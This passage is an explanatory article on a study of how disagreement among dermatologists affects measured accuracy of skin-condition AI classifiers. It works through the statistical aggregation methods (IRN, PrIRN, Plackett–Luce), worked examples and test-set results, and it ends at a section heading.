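# David Stutz's dermatology study on evaluating AI when expert labels are uncertain

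## The single-label standard and the study's objection to it

Before a medical AI system is offered to hospitals, its developers usually run it on cases it has not seen and report how often its output matches a set of reference answers. Machine-learning researchers call these answers the *ground truth*. In image-based medicine they are often doctors' opinions, and doctors often disagree. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines how accounting for that disagreement affects measured accuracy, using photographs of skin conditions as a case study.

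Stutz and his colleagues argue that the usual procedure wrongly treats the ground truth as fixed and certain, and tends to make systems look more accurate than they are. They replace the single reference answer for each patient with a statistical model of expert opinion, draw many possible answers from it, and average the system's score over them.

David Stutz, the lead author, is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and most of the 19 co-authors worked there or at Google. Four of them (Yuan Liu, Yun Liu, Dale Webster and Greg Corrado) helped build the dermatology system whose data and testing method the study re-examines, so the criticism comes partly from the system's own developers. The authors posted a preprint on July 5, 2023 and a revised version on April 13, 2025. The journal *Medical Image Analysis* published the work in 2025 as *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain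 ground truth*.

### How testers arrive at one right answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on most of their cases and hold back the rest for testing. Several experts give an opinion, called an *annotation*, on each held-out case. The testers then combine the annotations, which is called *aggregation*. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2020) describes two standard ways of handling experts who disagree: take the majority opinion as the correct label, or model the correct label as a distribution over the possible answers. Some researchers train their systems on such distributions, but Stutz and colleagues observe that most use a single label for testing.

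The usual score is *top-k accuracy*. A classifier gives every condition on its list a number, and the testers sort the conditions by that number. If the reference label is among the *k* highest, the case counts as a hit. For *N* test cases, with reference label $y_i$ for case *i* and $C_k(x_i)$ for the system's *k* best guesses from the images $x_i$,

$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\,[\,y_i \in C_k(x_i)\,],$$

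where the bracketed term is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Everything in the formula depends on $y_i$ being right.

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019) described the system behind the study's data in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020. They trained a neural network at Google Health on photographs and patient information. On 26 common conditions, its top-1 accuracy was 0.71 and its top-3 accuracy was 0.93, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*. On a smaller set of cases that dermatologists also diagnosed, the system's top-1 accuracy was 0.66 and the dermatologists' was 0.63.

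Comparisons between newer skin AI and specialists are still close. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis and found that AI systems performed on par with dermatologists, although many of the studies carried a risk of bias. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a different result from a test with 652 physicians, in which a recent foundation model beat the less experienced clinicians but fell short of the experts. When AI and clinicians score within a few points of each other, a modest number of doubtful labels can decide which ranks higher.

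A biopsy can usually confirm or rule out a suspected melanoma, but most rashes never go to a laboratory, so testers have only doctors' opinions to rely on. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Mermel (2021) takes a strict view of such cases. Medical researchers reserve the term "reference standard" for the best available way of establishing whether a patient has a condition. Where no agreed gold standard exists, a proxy that closely tracks the clinical outcome can serve. Without such a proxy, Mermel argues, developers should stop claiming accuracy and report only agreement with a comparison method. Stutz and colleagues still report accuracy, but they change the reference answers used to calculate it.

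### What the label leaves out

A dermatologist working from a few photographs and some notes cannot press on the lesion, examine it under magnification, question the patient or take a tissue sample, as they could in a clinic. Instead of naming one condition, they will often give a *differential diagnosis*, which is a ranked list, possibly with ties, of the conditions that could explain what is visible.

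Reducing several such lists to one label discards each doctor's doubt. A dermatologist who lists an ordinary mole first and melanoma second probably wants someone to see the patient soon because of the possible melanoma, which the label "mole" leaves out. Using one label also discards the disagreement between doctors, since cases where all the annotators agree and cases where they disagree get labels that are treated the same.

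One case in the study's appendix suffers from both problems. Three dermatologists annotated it:

- One listed pyoderma gangrenosum (an inflammatory disease that produces deep ulcers) and venous stasis ulcer (a wound due to poor return of blood from the leg) as equally likely.
- Another tied arterial ulcer, which comes from poor blood supply, with calciphylaxis, in which calcium deposits block small vessels.
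- The remaining doctor named only cellulitis, a bacterial infection.

No condition appears on two lists, and the choice affects treatment. Doctors treat cellulitis with antibiotics and pyoderma gangrenosum by suppressing the immune system.

Inverse rank normalization, the weighting rule used in earlier work on these data, splits a doctor's first-place point among tied conditions. Cellulitis therefore gets a full point and the other four conditions get half a point each. Cellulitis becomes the label although only one of the three doctors named it, and only because that doctor offered no alternative. One classifier in the study gave diabetic ulcer, pyoderma gangrenosum and venous stasis ulcer as its three best guesses, including both conditions on one dermatologist's list, but scores zero against this label. Another gave arterial ulcer, cellulitis and pyoderma gangrenosum, and scores full marks.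 The second set of guesses may well be better, since it includes a condition from each of the three doctors, but the difference in quality is surely smaller than the difference between zero and full marks.

### Two sources of doubt

Stutz and colleagues distinguish between doubt that the labelling process creates and doubt that is already present in the case.

*Annotation uncertainty* comes from mistakes, inexperience, or too few experts in the labelling process. Suppose a photograph clearly shows ringworm on a child's arm, but one of three annotators hurries and writes eczema. Two more opinions, or a more careful annotator, would probably correct the label.

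*Inherent uncertainty* remains because the image and notes do not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. An early melanoma and an odd-looking but harmless mole can look the same in an ordinary photograph. Excellent dermatologists will then disagree or hedge, and they will be right to do so. A biopsy might settle the question, but it would add evidence that the classifier did not have.

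More annotators, or better ones, can reduce annotation uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty. Stutz and colleagues consider the limiting case of unlimited annotators, where testers would know exactly how expert opinion on a lesion divides. Opinion might still split roughly 60% for a mole and 40% for melanoma, so there would be no single right answer to grade the AI against.

Annotation uncertainty and inherent uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice because both show up as doctors writing down different conditions. Persistent disagreement among many experienced annotators suggests a hard case, but unclear instructions can produce the same pattern on an easy one. Telling them apart would be very useful to anyone with a labelling budget, since paying for new opinions only helps where the old ones were flawed. The authors acknowledge that their measures respond directly to annotation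 uncertainty and capture inherent uncertainty only to the extent that it affects the annotations.

### The photographs and the people who labelled them

The study uses the dataset of Liu and colleagues, which contains 16,225 cases from 17 sites across California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to three photographs per case with consumer-grade digital cameras, so lighting, angle and background vary a lot. The patients include all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard grading of how skin reacts to sunlight.

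Stutz and colleagues used 12,335 cases to train classifiers, 1,951 for validation (choosing between versions of a model during development) and 1,939 for the final test. A few patients had several cases because they visited more than once. The authors kept all of a patient's cases in the same part of the split, so that no classifier was tested on a patient it had trained on. They also kept the mix of conditions similar across the parts. There are 419 possible conditions, of which a few are common and a great many are rare.

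The annotators were board-certified dermatologists from the United States or India with 5 to 30 years of experience. All were seeing patients at the time and had passed a test on the labelling software. For each case, a dermatologist searched SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, selected one or more conditions and gave each a confidence rating. Researchers later mapped these entries to the 419 conditions. Labelling ran alongside data collection between 2010 and 2018, so different cases went to different dermatologists. Each case has at least three annotations, but the number varies.

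The authors used the confidence ratings only to rank each doctor's conditions, because dermatologists use such ratings differently. One doctor's middling score may reflect as much confidence as another's high one. Conditions with equal ratings are tied. Each opinion therefore becomes a partial ranking, in which some conditions share a place and most of the 419 are unranked.

Each condition also has a fixed risk level of low, medium or high. Melanoma, for example, is high-risk for every patient. When the authors sorted cases by the risk level of the top label, they were surprised to find that high-risk cases had fewer annotators on average than low-risk ones, but more distinct conditions among their answers. The labels are therefore weakest for the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

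### Earlier answers to expert disagreement

Statisticians have worked on disagreement between annotators for decades. Dawid and Skene proposed the classic approach in 1979, using anaesthetists' ratings of patients before surgery as their example. They assumed that every patient belongs to one true class and that every annotator has a personal table of error rates. Write $\pi^{r}_{kl}$ for the probability that annotator *r* answers *l* when the truth is *k*, and $p_k$ for how common class *k* is. Given the answers $a_1, \dots, a_R$ from *R* annotators, the probability that the true class is *k* is then

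$$P(k \mid a_1, \dots, a_R) \propto p_k \prod_{r=1}^{R} \pi^{r}_{k a_r}.$$

If one doctor often mistakes moles for melanoma and a colleague rarely does, the colleague's melanoma diagnosis counts for more. Nobody knows the true classes or the error rates at first, so the procedure starts from a guess at the classes, estimates each annotator's error rates from that guess, uses the rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In *Learning From Noisy Labels by Regularized Estimation of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno (2019) applied the same idea to neural networks that classify images, reasoning that if you know how each annotator errs, you can correct the labels and train on cleaner data.

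Such models handle annotation uncertainty well but are less suited to inherent uncertainty, because they assume a single true label and attribute every disagreement to error. When a photograph cannot settle the diagnosis, two doctors may disagree without either having made a mistake. The models are also hard to apply here because, with 419 conditions, one dermatologist's error table has 175,561 cells, more than ten times the number of cases in the dataset. Stutz and colleagues object more generally that much of the field treats disagreement as noise in the labels, which in their view addresses the symptoms rather than the uncertain ground truth.

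Two newer proposals change the evaluation itself, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as the closest to their own. One is the discrepancy ratio, which Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues use in *Discrepancy Ratio* to compare a model's predictions with those of human annotators while accounting for how much the annotators differ among themselves. An easily interpreted variant in *Learn2Agree* (2021) divides the model's average agreement with the annotators by the average agreement between pairs of annotators. A value above 1 means the model does better than the average annotator. Daks and colleagues found that their models outperformed even the best human experts on two medical-imaging tasks.

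The other proposal is the disagreement deconvolution, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2021 for tasks such as spotting toxic comments, where people disagree because their values differ. The same person may also answer differently on different days, so the method first removes that inconsistency to estimate each annotator's stable opinion. It then scores the classifier against those opinions. This estimates how much of the population agrees with the classifier, whereas a conventional score measures how often it matches the majority label. On one toxic-comment task, the correction lowered a score from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

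Stutz and colleagues find both methods too narrow for dermatology, arguing that they cover only binary tasks and expect a single label from each annotator. The objection about binary tasks seems too strong for the discrepancy ratio, because Daks and colleagues present their framework as independent of the task and binary classification as a special case with simpler formulas. The objection about single labels is stronger. *Learn2Agree*, for example, measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance and requires exactly one answer from each person. If a dermatologist ranks three conditions and ties two of them, testers would have to devise a different measure of agreement or discard most of the doctor's answer.

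A ratio of agreements also doesn't measure whether a diagnosis is correct, which is what a hospital is likely to want to know. A system that always returned the majority opinion would tend to agree with the annotators more than they agree with each other, so it would tend to score above 1, even when the majority was wrong or the photograph didn't show enough for a firm diagnosis.

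## One lesion and six dermatologists: how the method works

Stutz and colleagues explain their method with one skin lesion that six dermatologists annotated. The dermatologists were mainly split between hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. The dataset rates hemangioma as medium-risk and melanoma as high-risk, so the diagnosis could affect how urgently the patient sees a specialist.

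### The fixed rule picks hemangioma

Inverse rank normalization (IRN), which splits points between tied conditions, gives a weight of 1 to the first place in a dermatologist's list, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third and so on. Conditions that the dermatologist did not list get nothing. If dermatologist *r* puts condition *y* in place $i_r$, in a group of $n_r$ tied conditions, the condition's score over all the dermatologists who listed it is

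$$s(y) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{i_r \, n_r}.$$

For this lesion the points add up as follows:

| Dermatologist | Ranking | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hemangioma, then a tie between ordinary mole, melanoma and bruising | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A tie between hemangioma, melanoma and skin tag | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Melanoma only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Hemangioma, then melanoma, then ordinary mole | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
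| 5 and 6 together | Mostly other conditions, including atypical mole | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 1/2 |
| Total | | 2.83 | 2.33 | 3.50 |

Dividing each condition's points by the total of 8.67 gives hemangioma a share of 0.33 and melanoma 0.27. The remaining points are spread over several other diagnoses, so hemangioma ranks first. With hemangioma as the label, a classifier can get a perfect score without predicting melanoma, even though nearly all the dermatologists listed it.

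The result also depends on IRN adding up everyone's points before rescaling them, which gives dermatologists who write longer lists more influence. Dermatologist 3, who named only melanoma, contributes one point in total, while dermatologist 4 contributes 1.83. If each list were worth the same total, melanoma would narrowly overtake hemangioma and become the label. The paper doesn't include this alternative.

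### Drawing many answers around the IRN result

Stutz and colleagues replace the label with *plausibilities*, a set of probabilities over the 419 conditions that adds up to 1. Six opinions are too few to determine these probabilities exactly, so the researchers draw many sets of plausibilities for each case (1,000 in their experiments). The variation between these sets represents the annotation uncertainty.

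Their simpler way of making the draws is probabilistic IRN (PrIRN). It uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions:

$$\lambda \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\gamma \hat{\lambda}).$$

Here $\hat{\lambda}$ holds the IRN shares, such as 0.33 for hemangioma, and $\lambda$ is one draw of the plausibilities. The draws average out to the IRN shares, and a higher *reliability*, $\gamma$, keeps them closer to those shares. The authors suggest thinking of $\gamma$ as a number of annotators. The draws vary as much as they would if $\gamma$ people had each named one condition, in the proportions that IRN gives.

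The paper does not report the effect on this lesion, but it is easy to calculate. Hemangioma's share of the combined plausibility of hemangioma and melanoma follows a beta distribution with parameters $0.33\gamma$ and $0.27\gamma$. Hemangioma therefore outranks melanoma in about 60% of draws at $\gamma = 10$, 66% at $\gamma = 30$ and 77% at $\gamma = 100$. These values of $\gamma$ span the range tested in the preprint. Even at the highest, melanoma outranks hemangioma in almost a quarter of draws. At $\gamma = 1{,}000$ it would do so in about 1%, and with unlimited reliability every draw would equal the IRN result.

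PrIRN uses IRN's weights, which Stutz and colleagues concede look fairly arbitrary. Dermatology gives no reason to count a second-place diagnosis as exactly half of a first-place one. PrIRN also treats the points as separate votes for single conditions, but a dermatologist who has ranked hemangioma first will not choose it again for second place.

### A model of how dermatologists write their lists

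The authors' other approach begins with a description of how a list comes about. In the Plackett–Luce model, a dermatologist draws conditions one after another, with probabilities proportional to their plausibilities, and never draws the same condition twice. Dermatologist 4 listed hemangioma (H), melanoma (M) and ordinary mole (N) in that order. Since the plausibilities add up to 1, the probability of this list is

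$$\lambda_H \times \frac{\lambda_M}{1-\lambda_H} \times \frac{\lambda_N}{1-\lambda_H-\lambda_M}.$$

Suppose the plausibilities were 0.4 for hemangioma, 0.3 for melanoma, 0.2 for a mole and 0.1 for everything else. The probability of dermatologist 4's list would be 0.4 × 0.3/0.6 × 0.2/0.3, or about 0.13. If hemangioma and melanoma swapped values, it would fall to about 0.11, so this list is mild evidence for hemangioma. Dermatologist 3 listed only melanoma, and the probability of that list is 0.3 before the swap and 0.4 after it. Multiplying the two dermatologists' probabilities gives 0.040 before the swap and 0.046 after, so their lists together slightly favour melanoma. The full method does the same with all six lists and considers every possible set of plausibilities instead of just two.

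Ties complicate the calculation. Dermatologist 1 put three conditions in joint second place, which is compatible with six different orders, and the model has to add up the probabilities of all of them. The number of orders grows very quickly: ten tied conditions can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Stutz and colleagues avoid listing them with a recursion over subsets of the tied group. Let $\bar{Z}$ be the total plausibility of all the conditions ranked below the group. For each subset *A* of the group they calculate

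$$R(A) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} R(A \setminus \{a\})}{\bar{Z} + \sum_{a \in A} \lambda_a}, \qquad R(\emptyset) = 1,$$

where $A \setminus \{a\}$ means *A* without condition *a*. They start with single conditions and work up to the whole group. Multiplying the final value by the plausibilities of all the tied conditions gives the probability of the tie. The shortcut works because the probability of the next choice depends only on which conditions remain, and not on the order in which the others were removed. Ten tied conditions have only 1,024 subsets. For a three-way tie there is no saving, since three conditions have eight subsets and only six orders.

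These formulas give the probability of the lists for known plausibilities, but the testers know the lists and need the plausibilities. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

$$p(\lambda \mid b^1, \dots, b^R) \propto p(\lambda) \prod_{r=1}^{R} p(b^r \mid \lambda),$$

where $b^r$ is the list from dermatologist *r* and $p(\lambda)$ is a starting assumption about the plausibilities, made before looking at any lists. No simple formula exists for the resulting distribution, so the authors draw from it by Gibbs sampling, a technique that updates one group of unknown quantities at a time while holding the others fixed.

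The sampler treats each list as the result of a race in which more plausible conditions tend to finish sooner. It repeats three steps:

1. For each list, draw a complete order of the conditions that agrees with what the dermatologist wrote, which breaks the ties at random according to the current plausibilities.
2. Draw finishing times that agree with this order.
3. Draw new plausibilities from the finishing times. Conditions that finished early tend to get higher values.

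After enough rounds, the plausibilities from step 3 behave like draws from the distribution that Bayes' rule describes.

Stutz and colleagues set reliability in this model by entering every dermatologist's list several times, from once to ten times in the preprint. Raising the plausibilities to the power $\gamma$ would be more natural, but the sampler would no longer work. Ten repetitions have the same effect as having 60 dermatologists, with ten writing each of the six lists. A reliability of 10 therefore means something different in the two models, and the researchers do not compare the values directly.

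### Scoring a classifier against the draws

Each draw has a most plausible condition. Write $y_i^{(m)}$ for that condition in draw *m* for case *i*, with *M* draws in total. The authors define *annotation certainty* as the share of draws that agree on the most frequent top condition:

$$\text{certainty}_i = \max_{y} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\,[\,y_i^{(m)} = y\,].$$

If hemangioma ranks first in every draw, the certainty is 1. If it ranks first in 600 of 1,000 draws and melanoma ranks first in the rest, the certainty is 0.6.

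*Uncertainty-adjusted top-k accuracy* is ordinary top-*k* accuracy with the fixed label replaced by the top condition of each draw, averaged over the draws:

$$\text{adjusted top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\,[\,y_i^{(m)} \in C_k(x_i)\,].$$

As before, $C_k(x_i)$ contains the classifier's *k* best guesses. When all the draws for a case are identical, the inner average is 1 or 0 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The adjusted top-1 score cannot exceed annotation certainty, because a classifier with only one guess can do no better than name the condition that wins most often across the draws. A score well below 100% may therefore reflect doubtful cases as much as a poor classifier.

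The paper compares two classifiers on the lesion. The three best guesses of model A are atypical mole, hemangioma and ordinary mole. Model B has hemangioma, ordinary mole and melanoma. Their top-3 scores, with reliability at a medium setting, are:

| Reference answer | Model A (omits melanoma) | Model B (includes melanoma) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed IRN label | 1 | 1 |
| Plackett–Luce draws | 0.70 | 1.00 |
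| PrIRN draws | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The fixed label gives the two classifiers the same score, although model A left out a possible cancer. Both new methods score them differently. Under Plackett–Luce, model B never misses and model A misses 30% of the time, so melanoma must be the top condition in about 30% of the draws. The annotation certainty for this lesion is therefore at most 0.70.

Model A's PrIRN score of 0.52 is hard to reconcile with the published formula. Model B's 0.99 means that conditions outside its list almost never come first. Nearly all of model A's misses must then be draws in which melanoma beats hemangioma, which happens at most 40% of the time at the reliabilities tested in the study. Model A should therefore score about 0.6 or more. The software behind the figure may handle ties or long lists slightly differently from the formula, but this is only a guess. Readers can investigate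 using Google DeepMind's repository *Evaluation and calibration with uncertain ground truth*, which contains the dermatologists' lists, the classifiers' predictions and the code for PrIRN and Plackett–Luce, but not the photographs. The discrepancy doesn't change the order of the two classifiers, but it may exaggerate the gap between PrIRN and Plackett–Luce.

Adjusted accuracy can also fail to penalize a classifier for missing a plausible condition, since it uses only the top condition from each draw. If testers were certain that expert opinion on a lesion split 60% to 40% between mole and melanoma, nearly every draw would rank mole first. Annotation certainty would be close to 1, and a classifier that omitted melanoma would again get full marks. The same happens in the six-dermatologist example at very high reliability, even though melanoma's average plausibility under PrIRN stays at 0.27.

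Stutz and colleagues offer two further scores that consider more than the top condition. *Set accuracy* is the share of draws in which the classifier's top *k* guesses are exactly the *k* most plausible conditions, in any order. If a draw's top three are hemangioma, melanoma and ordinary mole, model B gets 1 and model A gets 0. This score is strict, especially for long lists, because a list with one wrong condition gets 0, the same as a list with three.

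*Average overlap* gives partial credit. It compares the classifier's best guess with the top condition in the draw, then the best two with the top two, and so on, and averages the fractions shared. Suppose the draw ranks hemangioma, melanoma and mole in that order, and a classifier ranks melanoma, hemangioma and mole. The fractions are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. If the classifier instead gets hemangioma right but swaps the other two, the fractions are 1, 1/2 and 1, and the average rises to 0.83, because errors further down the list lower the score less.

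None of these scores accounts for how dangerous a condition is. Omitting melanoma lowers model A's score exactly as much as omitting a harmless rash that came first equally often would. A hospital would presumably want a larger penalty for omitting melanoma and would have to add it separately.

### The assumptions behind the draws

Both models rest on assumptions that Stutz and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The Plackett–Luce calculation multiplies the probabilities of the six lists, which is valid only if the dermatologists' opinions are independent once the plausibilities are known. Dermatologists who trained in similar programmes may make the same mistakes. If all six tend to overlook an unusual form of melanoma, the model still treats their agreement as six separate pieces of evidence, and the draws will vary too little. Researchers on crowdsourced labels have developed models without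 this assumption, but Stutz and colleagues use the simpler one.

The inference doesn't use the photograph. Two lesions with identical lists get the same distribution of plausibilities, even if one picture is sharp and the other is blurred. The model therefore treats a clear case the same as an ambiguous one on which the dermatologists happened to agree. Using the photographs would probably require another image classifier to help set the reference answers, and its errors might resemble those of the classifiers under test.

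For simplicity, the study uses the same reliability value for every dermatologist, although some were probably better than others at diagnosing particular diseases. The Dawid–Skene approach would try to estimate these differences.

There is also no agreed way to set the reliability value. The authors say that specialists' knowledge or additional data could help, but they treat reliability as a free parameter and report results over a range. This is reasonable for research but less convenient for a regulator deciding whether a product passes, because a developer could choose the reliability that makes its system look best. Fixing the range before the test would remove much of that freedom.

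Stutz and colleagues anticipate a more general objection, that they have introduced a statistical model into what should be a neutral measurement. They concede that their model is not guaranteed to arrive at the true probabilities, even with an unlimited number of annotators. But they reply that almost every benchmark with expert labels already assumes a model of how experts annotate, usually without stating it. Marking against the fixed IRN label, for example, is equivalent to using PrIRN with unlimited reliability, which means trusting the dermatologists' combined ranking completely. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) supports this reply, arguing that a "correct" answer based on a majority label is not objective in fields such as medicine, and that when the answers are very uncertain, conventional scores may not distinguish an expert from someone labelling at random.

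The reply shows that the fixed label also depends on assumptions. For this lesion, unlimited trust is the least believable setting, because six qualified people produced such different lists. But that doesn't make either of the new models right. Stutz and colleagues reasonably prefer Plackett–Luce because PrIRN handles ties unintuitively, but they have no independent record of the true plausibilities to check it against. The published scores for model A differ by 0.18 between Plackett–Luce and PrIRN, even though the lesion and the six lists are the same. A fixed label at least gives everyone the same number, whereas testers who adopt the new method would need to report which model and reliabilities they used.

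## Results on the full test set

Stutz and colleagues ran this evaluation on all 1,939 test cases. They trained 30 image classifiers, randomly varying the network size and two training settings, then picked four at random, which they call models A to D. A random choice suited them because they were studying the scoring, not trying to build the best classifier. But four closely related classifiers are a small sample for conclusions about rankings.

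Before the test, the researchers had trained these classifiers to predict each case's full set of IRN shares. They then kept the version of each classifier with the highest top-3 accuracy against the fixed IRN label.

The researchers drew 1,000 sets of plausibilities for each test case at each of five reliability settings. They varied reliability by setting $\gamma$ to 10, 20, 30, 50 or 100 in PrIRN, and by entering every dermatologist's list 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 times in Plackett–Luce. They also used a fixed label as a comparison for each statistical model, which was the IRN label for PrIRN and, for Plackett–Luce, the top condition in the single set of plausibilities that best explains the lists. They published most of the scores as curves without a table, so only some findings have exact figures.

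### How many labels are in doubt

At a medium reliability setting, annotation certainty is well below 1 for at least a quarter of the cases. An appendix to the revised paper reports certainty below 99% in 59% of cases. That cut-off is strict, because a case falls below it even if the same condition ranks first in 985 of 1,000 draws. The first figure is therefore a better guide to how often the label is in serious doubt. Both figures depend on the reliability setting, since average certainty rises as the researchers place more trust in the dermatologists.

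For comparison, the preprint applies the same measure to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Only 178 of its 10,000 test images have a certainty below 99%. Animals and vehicles are easier to identify than skin conditions, but the number of annotators also matters. About 50 people labelled each CIFAR-10 image, whereas some of the skin cases have only three opinions.

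The draws agree even less on which conditions belong in the top two or top three. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. If every dermatologist names only psoriasis, the lists contain no information about second or third place, and the Plackett–Luce draws fill those places almost arbitrarily.

### Accuracy when the label can change

Adjusted top-3 accuracy falls as reliability falls, and models usually score higher against the fixed labels than against the draws. At medium reliability, model A's adjusted score is well below 1 on at least a quarter of the cases, because its three guesses omit a condition that ranks first in some of the draws.

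Two difficult cases in the appendix show how individual scores change. One is the ulcer with five possible diagnoses, whose fixed label is cellulitis. The other is a scalp problem for which three dermatologists' diagnoses had no condition in common. The fixed-label scores below follow from the published IRN rule, which makes folliculitis (inflamed hair follicles) the label for the scalp case.

| Case | Classifier | Fixed IRN label | Plackett–Luce draws | PrIRN draws |
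|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | Model A | 0 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Ulcer | Model D | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Scalp | Model A | 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Scalp | Model B | 1 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

For the ulcer, scoring against the draws reduces an all-or-nothing difference to about 0.2. For the scalp, both classifiers would get full marks under the usual procedure with a fixed label, but their scores differ against the draws and neither does well.

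The ulcer scores may also explain model A's 0.52 on the six-dermatologist lesion. If IRN split each point between tied conditions, as the published rule requires, model A could score at most 0.33 on the ulcer and model D at least 0.67, whatever the reliability. They actually score close to 2/5 and 3/5, as they would if all five conditions had equal weight, so the software seems to give every tied condition the full point. On the six-dermatologist lesion, hemangioma would then have 3.50 points and melanoma 3.33, so each would rank first in roughly half the draws, consistent with the 0.52. Both cases in the table would also have five conditions tied for first place, so an arbitrary tie-break would decide the fixed label.

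Across the full test set of 1,939 cases, top-3 accuracy varies by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst of the 1,000 draws. That is about 78 cases changing from a miss to a hit, which could easily reverse the order of two similar products. But these are the extremes of 1,000 draws, and if the scores follow a bell curve, a 4-point range implies a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. The choice of patients for the test set probably adds slightly more noise, since any accuracy between 60% and 90% has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.1 points on a sample this size.

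The range is this narrow partly because the method draws plausibilities independently for each case, so lucky and unlucky labels mostly cancel out. The 4-point range does not reflect mistakes that dermatologists share, because those would not cancel out.

### Second and third guesses

Set accuracy, which requires the classifier's top two or three conditions to match those of the draw exactly, is far lower than ordinary top-*k* accuracy. Stutz and colleagues conclude from this that the classifiers perform poorly on conditions that probably belong in second or third place. They worry that seeing seemingly random conditions there could confuse patients or make them anxious.

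Part of the drop comes from the reference answers, since no classifier can match every draw when the top three changes between draws. But set accuracy falls considerably further than agreement between the draws on the top two or three, so the classifiers must be responsible for much of the drop. They could learn something about lower-ranked conditions, because their training targets included every condition that a dermatologist had listed. But the researchers chose between versions of each classifier using only the top label, so they did not select for this ability.

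The four classifiers also rank differently on set accuracy, so a developer who chose between them on ordinary accuracy could pick one that is worse at producing a full differential diagnosis. The choice between PrIRN and Plackett–Luce affects set accuracy more than ordinary accuracy. Average overlap, which gives partial credit, produces higher scores that vary less between draws, so it is a more practical measure for a system that shows users a ranked list.

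### Checks on annotation certainty

Largely the same cases are uncertain under both statistical models. The models' annotation certainties have a correlation of 0.9, though the two values for a single case can differ a lot.

The researchers also compared certainty with a simpler measure of agreement. They left out each dermatologist in turn, combined the remaining opinions with IRN, checked whether the resulting top condition appeared anywhere on the omitted dermatologist's list, and averaged the results. This measure had a correlation of 0.85 with annotation certainty under Plackett–Luce, so certainty does seem to reflect how much the dermatologists disagreed. However, both checks use the same lists as the method, so they can't be used to tell whether the dermatologists were right.

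For at least 250 cases, about one in eight, placing more trust in the annotators by raising the reliability parameter does not seem to increase certainty. Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence that many of the disagreements reflect inherent uncertainty.

Another case in the appendix shows why the evidence is weaker than it looks. Six dermatologists each named one condition. Two chose seborrheic keratosis (a harmless, wart-like growth), two chose lentigo (a flat brown spot), and the others chose actinic keratosis and a common wart. The two leading conditions have equal support, so neither can rank first in more than about half the draws at any reliability. Raising the reliability is like copying the same six opinions, which leaves the tie in place, though a seventh dermatologist might break it. Certainty that stays low therefore indicates that opinion is evenly divided, which could be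 because the photograph is unclear or the panel is too small.

### High-risk cases

Advice to a patient often depends more on the risk level than on the exact condition. Two harmless rashes may call for the same advice, while a suspected melanoma calls for a specialist. Stutz and colleagues therefore also calculated annotation certainty for the three risk levels, which they derived from the plausibilities of the conditions. Disagreements between conditions at the same risk level don't lower this certainty, so the share of cases with certainty below 99% falls from 59% to 38.2%, which leaves the risk level in some doubt for roughly 740 cases.

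They also calculated an *expected risk* for each draw, counting low risk as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2. If the plausibilities add up to 0.5 for low-risk conditions, 0.3 for medium and 0.2 for high, the expected risk is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Most cases do not fall exactly on 0, 1 or 2, because the dermatologists' lists usually contain evidence for more than one risk level. The average can hide important differences, because an expected risk of 1 could mean a definite medium-risk condition or an even split between a harmless condition and a cancer.

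This causes a problem for accuracy on high-risk cases, which testers often report separately as a safety statistic, because they must first decide which cases are high-risk. The six-dermatologist lesion has a fixed label of hemangioma, which is medium-risk, so testers would leave it out, and Model A's failure to list melanoma would not affect its high-risk accuracy. But melanoma ranks first in about 30% of the Plackett–Luce draws, and in those draws the lesion belongs in the high-risk group.

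One solution would be to let the high-risk group change with the draws. The lesion would then count as a high-risk case with a weight of 0.3, and model B would get full credit for it and model A none. The researchers point out that the high-risk group is not well defined but do not report such a score.

### Two dermatologists look at the disagreements

To find out why the annotators disagreed, the researchers discussed some of the lowest-certainty cases with two board-certified US dermatologists. The two dermatologists saw the photographs, details such as the patient's age and sex, and the original annotations. They attributed most of the disagreement to inherent uncertainty, such as missing information or inconclusive pictures. They blamed the annotators in only a few cases, for reasons such as inexperience or ignoring the patient's details.

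If this is right, the hardest cases need better photographs or additional tests more than they need extra annotators. But an informal study with two reviewers can establish little. The paper does not report how many cases they discussed or how often they agreed with each other. Both already knew the labelling tool. Before judging the annotations, they also saw them and tried to work out their colleagues' reasoning, which may have made the disagreement seem more reasonable to them. A stronger study would have a larger panel diagnose the cases without seeing earlier answers, then count the reasons for disagreement using categories fixed in advance.

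Stutz and colleagues also cite the review as support for their view that the adjusted scores take both kinds of uncertainty into account. The review does not support this view, because the reviewers examined the reasons for disagreement and did not assess the scores.

### What "overestimates" can mean

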